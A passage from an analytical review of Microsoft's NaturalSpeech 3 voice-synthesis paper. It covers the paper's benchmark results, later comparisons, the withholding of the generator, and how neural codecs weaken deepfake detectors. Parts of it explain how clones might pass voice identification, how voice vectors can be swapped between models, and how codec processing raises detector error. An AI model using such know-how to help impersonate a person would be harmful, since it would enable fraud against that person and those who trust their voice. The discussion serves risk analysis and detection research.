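| ICML version, 40 sentences | 0.34% | 1.81% |
| ICML version, 1,205 sentences | 2.14% | 2.41% |
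| Second recogniser, 40 sentences | 0.68% | 1.13% |
| Second recogniser, 1,205 sentences | 1.78% | 1.99% |

In the arXiv version, Ju and colleagues wrote that the system had a better WER than the recordings, "proving the high intelligibility". That claim was already doubtful, because the second recogniser's result on the same 40 sentences, included in the appendix, favoured the recordings. In the ICML version, they changed the recordings' WER on this small set to 0.34% without explanation. They also called the system and the recordings "comparable" on the larger set, which is a fair description of 2.14% and 2.41%.

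The set of 40 sentences was too small to settle the matter. It holds roughly 900 words, so an error rate of 1.81% is about 16 mistakes and 0.34% is about three.

### Emotional speech

Audiobook narration is mostly even in tone, so Ju and colleagues also tested prosody on strongly emotional readings by actors from the RAVDESS dataset. They gave the system a prompt in one emotion and compared its output with the same actor's real reading of the target sentence. The average spectral distance (MCD) was 4.28, better than the 4.44 for Mega-TTS 2, the next-best system. MCD is affected by the voice's timbre as well as its melody, so it measures prosody only roughly.

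The researchers then checked which of the actor's eight emotional readings each output was closest to. NaturalSpeech 3 matched the right one 52% of the time, compared with 40% for StyleTTS 2, which came second, and 12.5% for guessing. NaturalSpeech 3 was therefore the best overall at copying emotion, but it did not lead on every emotion. It had the lowest MCD for happy, sad, fearful and disgusted speech, while NaturalSpeech 2 was better on neutral and calm speech and Mega-TTS 2 on angry and surprised speech.

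Listeners preferred the real actors by 0.17, about twice the gap on LibriSpeech. Given these numbers, Ju and colleagues were right to limit the human-level claim to LibriSpeech.

### How much factorization contributes

Ju and colleagues tested whether separating the attributes helps by training a version without the separation. This version generated SoundStream tokens from coarse to fine, using 12 codebooks so that the codec's sound quality would match FACodec's. Sim-O fell from 0.67 to 0.55, WER rose from 1.81% to 2.49%, and listeners rated its naturalness 0.25 lower.

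These large drops support the design as a whole, but they don't show how much disentanglement contributed, because switching codecs changed several things at once. The SoundStream version had twice as many token sequences to generate, no timbre vector to copy from the prompt, and no phoneme labels in its codec's training. Any of these could account for part of the loss. Outside researchers also found a lot of information about the speaker's voice in FACodec's tokens, so clean separation of timbre is probably not the main reason the system works.

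A second experiment put factorized tokens into VALL-E. The model generated the prosody tokens in sequence and then filled in content and detail. Compared with the team's ordinary VALL-E, Sim-O rose from 0.47 to 0.57 and listeners preferred the result by 0.24, so the tokens help with a different kind of generator too. But WER fell only from 6.11% to 5.60%, which is still around three times NaturalSpeech 3's. NaturalSpeech 3's low error rate seems to come mostly from its generator, which fixes the timing of every phoneme in advance and so is less likely to skip or repeat words.

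### Scaling up

The arXiv version also reports what happened with more data and a larger model. The test used 30 internal clips and no listeners.

| Generator size | Training speech | Sim-O | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters | 1,000 hours | 0.69 | 3.39% |
| 500 million | 60,000 hours | 0.72 | 3.03% |
| 500 million | 200,000 hours | 0.73 | 2.83% |
| 1 billion | 200,000 hours | 0.75 | 2.62% |

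Every step up helped, which is encouraging, but the gains are small for a test of this size. If the clips average 20 words, the final improvement in WER amounts to a little more than one word across the whole test. In the first row, only the generator was limited to 1,000 hours of training data, because Ju and colleagues used the same FACodec throughout, trained on the full Libri-Light collection. The ICML version leaves out the scaling experiment.

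### Later comparisons

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) provide the best later evidence for the human-level claim in *MaskGCT*, a paper on another masked-token system. They obtained NaturalSpeech 3 samples and ran a new listening test on LibriSpeech. This time listeners rated NaturalSpeech 3 above the recordings by 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, and gave it 4.26 on SMOS against 4.05 for the recordings. MaskGCT was rated above the recordings by 0.10 and scored 4.27 on SMOS, so listeners rated the two systems almost equally.

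A second panel leaned towards the system, so the original 0.08 deficit looks like noise around parity. But the test was not fully independent, because two MaskGCT authors had worked on NaturalSpeech 3 and the comparison used ready-made samples. MaskGCT also copied the computed scores from the NaturalSpeech 3 paper, including the old 1.94% WER for recordings, so they provide no check on the original results.

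*E2 TTS* (2024) describes a much simpler system that needs no phoneme durations. All three of its variants beat NaturalSpeech 3 on CMOS, and similarity was about equal. The best variant scored −0.05 against recordings, which the paper treats as indistinguishable from human speech, citing NaturalSpeech 3 as a precedent. Such claims originally relied on a statistical test, but by then a small score difference had come to be accepted as enough. Every system in the comparison also outscored the recordings on SMOS, which is consistent with the explanation that closely copying a short prompt is enough to earn a higher score.

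*VALL-E 2* used yet another definition of "human parity", which required the system to score better than the recordings on WER, naturalness and similarity. In its own tests, NaturalSpeech 3 meets that standard only on similarity. *VALL-E 2* also argues that choosing durations in advance, as NaturalSpeech 3 does, restricts the range of possible speech and makes it less natural. The *E2 TTS* result is consistent with that argument, although E2 TTS differs from NaturalSpeech 3 in many other ways.

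Between April 2023 and September 2024, five systems reached or claimed parity with recordings on LibriSpeech. A benchmark on which every system ties with the human speakers is no longer much use for ranking them, but researchers have kept using it. *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) uses the same test set and measures WER with two speech recognisers. Work on the basic design also continues, and *SemaVoice* (2026) returns to generating speech in sequence, with continuous values instead of tokens. NaturalSpeech 3 is hard to rank against the systems of 2026 because outside teams can't run it on newer tests.

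Systems that could match human audiobook reading still fell short on expressive speech. In 2024, Wang, Zhan and colleagues reported that MaskGCT matched human recordings on LibriSpeech, but listeners preferred the human recordings by 0.31 points when the system was tested on a collection of emotional speech. Newer systems may well have narrowed the gap.

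## Impersonation risk and what was kept from release

Outside teams can't run NaturalSpeech 3 because Microsoft never released its generator, the set of networks that turns text into FACodec tokens. In a short impact statement, Ju and colleagues wrote that someone could misuse the system to fool software that identifies people by voice or to impersonate a specific speaker.

The statement calls for a robust detector of synthesised speech and a system for reporting suspected misuse. Ju and colleagues did not build either for the paper.

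The researchers also wrote that they had assumed the target speaker's agreement in their experiments. That assumption fits a user who clones their own voice, but the test voices came from public datasets, and a LibriVox volunteer who gives away a recording of a novel has not obviously agreed to have their voice copied. The assumption also leaves out the case the researchers warned about, in which the speaker has not agreed.

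### No stated reason

On the demo page, Ju and colleagues add that the research follows Microsoft's responsible AI principles and that the page is for research demonstration only. They do not explain there or in the paper why the generator stayed private. The Decoder's *Microsoft's NaturalSpeech 3 clones voices and emotions* reported that Microsoft was withholding it "for security reasons", but quoted nobody giving that reason. Microsoft Research's catalogue entry for the paper contains only the abstract. The link between the risks and the decision to withhold the generator is therefore an inference.

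The inference is plausible, but the impact statement is weak evidence for it, because similar wording has accompanied both released and unreleased models. Wang and colleagues used almost the same wording in the MaskGCT paper and released their model's weights. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, the project page for VALL-E 2, repeats much of it for a system that the company kept private. A commercial motive would also fit the facts, since Microsoft sells text-to-speech through Azure and Azure Speech staff co-wrote the NaturalSpeech 3 paper.

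### What became public

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Paper and audio samples | Public since March 2024 |
| FACodec code and checkpoints | Public since 12 March 2024 |
| Libri-Light, the main training audio | Already public |
| Generator weights | Not released |
| Speech recogniser and alignment tool for labelling the audio | Internal to Microsoft |
| 200,000-hour dataset for the scaling test | Internal to Microsoft |

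The missing dataset matters less than its size suggests because the main published results come from the version trained on Libri-Light. The generator is the part outsiders would need to clone a voice from text.

Amphion (2023), the toolkit that hosts FACodec, added the checkpoints a week after the paper appeared. The toolkit has an MIT licence, which permits commercial and research use and has no clause about consent or impersonation. Amphion's model card explains how to run FACodec but not how to train it.

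A developer known as Plachtaa, with support from Amphion, filled that gap by opening a repository of training code on 29 April 2024. Ju and colleagues had listed the need for transcripts as a limit on scaling. Plachtaa's version needs only audio files, with no phoneme or speaker labels, so people can train it on languages and voices that nobody has labelled. Plachtaa does not explain in the instructions what replaces the labels, but one step is to install a speech-recognition toolkit, so existing recognition models may be part of the replacement.

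Plachtaa also released a checkpoint trained on 50,000 hours of speech from more than a million speakers. That is far more speakers than Libri-Light has, but the average is less than three minutes of speech each, compared with about eight hours in Libri-Light. The retrained codec works at 24,000 samples a second instead of 16,000. Plachtaa published no test scores with the code, so it is unclear whether training without labels separates the attributes better or worse.

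The signs of uptake are modest. By April 2025 the repository had 198 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 22 forks (copies made for further work), and its code had last changed in August 2024. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, two demo apps used the original FACodec checkpoint, while 21 used the one from Wang and colleagues for MaskGCT. App counts exclude private use, and Hugging Face does not track FACodec's downloads.

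### How other developers explained their decisions

Meta AI said it withheld the Voicebox model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but it published the paper and audio samples. Its researchers also built a classifier to distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech, the kind of detector that Ju and colleagues later called for.

OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, its model that clones a voice from a 15-second sample. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which OpenAI published 24 days after the NaturalSpeech 3 paper, says that a small group of partners had been testing the model since late 2023. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was synthetic, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. The company gave the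 potential for misuse as its reason for caution, and it still had not committed to a wide release when it published *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that June.

Microsoft said it had "no plans" to put VALL-E 2 into a product or expand public access. It listed the misuse risks alongside this decision but did not explicitly give them as the reason. It also said that any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval, and it directed people to a portal for reporting abuse. The NaturalSpeech 3 paper contains the same warning about impersonation but no announcement about access.

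Microsoft sells voice cloning when it can control who uses it. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* describes the checks for Custom Neural Voice, an Azure service that builds a synthetic voice from a voice actor's recordings. The actor records a statement acknowledging the project, and speaker-verification software compares it with the training recordings before training can start. For the later Dragon model, which can mimic specific people, Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* lists terms that require the speaker's explicit consent, require disclosure that the speech is synthetic, and prohibit impersonation. A company cannot enforce such controls on people who download a checkpoint, so it could reasonably sell cloning as a service and still refuse to release the weights.

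VibeVoice, a later Microsoft speech system, shows how hard it is to reverse a release. Microsoft (2025) made the system open source on 25 August 2025 and removed its text-to-speech code 11 days later, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe or count those uses. Hugging Face still hosts weights for the seven-billion-parameter VibeVoice model, in a format that works with a widely used software library.

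### Whether the full model would make impersonation easier

Ju and colleagues published no argument for withholding the generator, so the case for doing so has to be reconstructed. The argument would be that the full model would make impersonation easier, that withholding it keeps that capability from people who would misuse it, that the released codec does not provide the same capability, and that the benefit outweighs the loss of independent testing.

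The published scores support the claim about impersonation. NaturalSpeech 3 came within 0.01 of real recordings on Sim-O, which uses the same kind of software as voice identification. A security check that used the Sim-O network with a fixed cut-off would probably accept many of the clones, although the average scores do not show how many.

Ju and colleagues showed that NaturalSpeech 3 can control attributes of speech separately, which adds another risk. An impersonator could combine a victim's voice from a cheerful video with the prosody of a frightened speaker, without needing a recording of the victim in distress.

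However, these tests used clean recordings of audiobook readers and actors, and a voice taken from a noisy video might be much harder to copy. Ju and colleagues also did not try the system on a working security check, or on a listener who had no reason to expect a fake.

A fraudster may not need a very good copy of a voice. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes cloning his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk with Qwen3-TTS, an openly available system. Although the recording was far from ideal, he thought the result could fool someone's grandmother over a poor phone line. Ronacher is a programmer giving his impression and ran no experiment, but the claim is believable because a phone call removes detail and the listener has no reference recording for comparison. If a rough clone is good enough for fraud, a better model adds less danger, which weakens the case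 for withholding NaturalSpeech 3 in particular.

### Whether withholding it denies anyone the ability

In March 2024, free voice-cloning software was clearly worse than NaturalSpeech 3. Ju and colleagues tested two systems with public checkpoints, StyleTTS 2 and HierSpeech++. HierSpeech++ was the better of the two at copying voices, but it scored 0.51 on Sim-O and 3.50 on SMOS, far behind NaturalSpeech 3. One journalist, writing in The Decoder, judged the NaturalSpeech 3 samples to be well short of ElevenLabs' commercial service, but a company that hosts its own model can at least block a customer or trace a recording.

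MaskGCT closed the gap in free software later in 2024. Its first author, Yuancheng Wang, was also one of NaturalSpeech 3's four lead authors. Wang and colleagues reported a Sim-O of 0.69 on LibriSpeech, slightly above NaturalSpeech 3's. They used public training data and eight A100 graphics cards, the same number and type that Ju and colleagues used to train their generator.

In some ways MaskGCT would be more useful to an impersonator than NaturalSpeech 3. It can generate speech in Chinese as well as English, and a further version added four languages. Wang and colleagues also tested it on English speakers with foreign accents, a likely weak point of NaturalSpeech 3. MaskGCT scored 0.72 on Sim-O, against 0.75 for real recordings, and listeners rated its speech 0.23 points more natural than the recordings.

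By 2026, voice cloning also required less equipment. Ronacher ran Qwen3-TTS, which can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, on an Apple computer. Keeping NaturalSpeech 3 private now does very little to keep voice cloning from anyone who can follow installation instructions.

A defender of the original decision could reply that a developer can't excuse a release by saying someone else will soon do the same. If every laboratory reasoned this way, none would hold anything back. A delay of several months can also help if others use the time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because Microsoft could still publish the generator but could not recall every copy of VibeVoice.

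That reply is a good defence of the decision made in March 2024, when the open alternatives were much weaker and nobody knew how long that would last, but it does little to justify the same policy in 2026.

### Whether FACodec supplies the ability anyway

FACodec can't read text aloud, but an impersonator can record the words himself and replace his own timbre vector with the victim's. Outside tests found that FACodec's conversions often keep traces of the original speaker, and that specialised conversion systems do better. The codec therefore added little to what was already available to someone who wanted a ready-made tool.

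A skilled team could go further and train a new generator on FACodec's tokens. According to Amphion's model card, researchers can do this with a design like VALL-E's or a diffusion model like NaturalSpeech 2's. Ju and colleagues had already tried the VALL-E approach, and it copied voices much less closely than the full NaturalSpeech 3 system. A team could also rebuild the NaturalSpeech 3 generator from the paper. Microsoft trained it for a million steps on eight A100s, which is too much for a casual fraudster but feasible for a company or a university laboratory.

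People can also combine released parts in ways the developers did not document. The Qwen3-TTS model that clones voices does not accept instructions such as "whisper", and the model that accepts instructions comes with nine built-in speakers. Ronacher extracted a voice vector with the cloning model and passed it to the other model in place of a built-in speaker. Developers who release a component therefore have to consider what it does in combination with everything else that is public, as well as what it does alone.

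FACodec still looks like a low-risk release by that standard. People with the skill to build a generator around it could soon download MaskGCT instead, which was easier.

### Detection and independent testing

Withholding the generator limits independent research. Wang and colleagues had to ask for NaturalSpeech 3 samples before their listeners could compare the two systems. Outsiders can't rerun the human-level test with more sentences, try the system on varied accents, or measure how often its cloned voices pass voice identification.

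It could also hinder work on the detectors that Ju and colleagues called for, because researchers need examples of the speech they are trying to catch. An open codec reduces this problem, because the generator's output has to pass through the codec's decoder, which leaves traces in the sound. For *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) ran speech through 31 open codecs to make training data, then collected output from 17 speech-generation systems for testing. They found that speech rebuilt by codecs trained detectors effectively. They also found that training a codec for disentanglement strongly affects the traces it leaves, so detector builders would benefit from having FACodec itself rather than a substitute such as EnCodec. This is probably the best argument for publishing the codec without the generator, although Ju and colleagues did not make it.

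The difficulty is that genuine speech can pass through a neural codec too. As *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out, the traces then appear in both real and fake recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives error rates for a detector on three standard test sets, before and after codec processing:

| Test set | Original audio | Average over seven neural codecs | Worst codec |
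|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.34% | 6.92% | 21.10% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.28% | 23.53% | 43.31% |
| FoR | 11.35% | 41.93% | 61.31% |

Guessing between two choices would be wrong about half the time, so the detector was close to useless on the FoR set after codec processing. The increase in error varied widely by codec. DAC, for instance, raised the error on In-the-Wild only from 8.28% to 8.65%. FACodec was not among the seven codecs tested.

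Adding speech processed by BigCodec, one of the codecs, to the detector's training data lowered the average error on FoR to 30.38%, which is still high. The same paper also found that when detectors are trained on codec-rebuilt speech as examples of fakes, as Chen and colleagues recommend, they learn to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery, so they may flag a real person whose call went through a codec. Changing the codecs might help. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a codec tuned with the help of a detector so that compression preserves more of the evidence. This codec substantially reduced detection errors at low data rates, including for detectors not used in the tuning.

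Detection is therefore not yet a dependable safeguard, which is a reason both to be cautious about releasing a strong cloning model and to give researchers more of its output to study. Microsoft could have provided that output without publishing the weights, by generating speech from sentences and consenting speakers' recordings that outside researchers submitted, or by giving a few laboratories supervised access, much as OpenAI did with its partners. The risk of impersonation is a reasonable argument against an open download in 2024, but it doesn't justify leaving outside researchers with no regular way to test the system.
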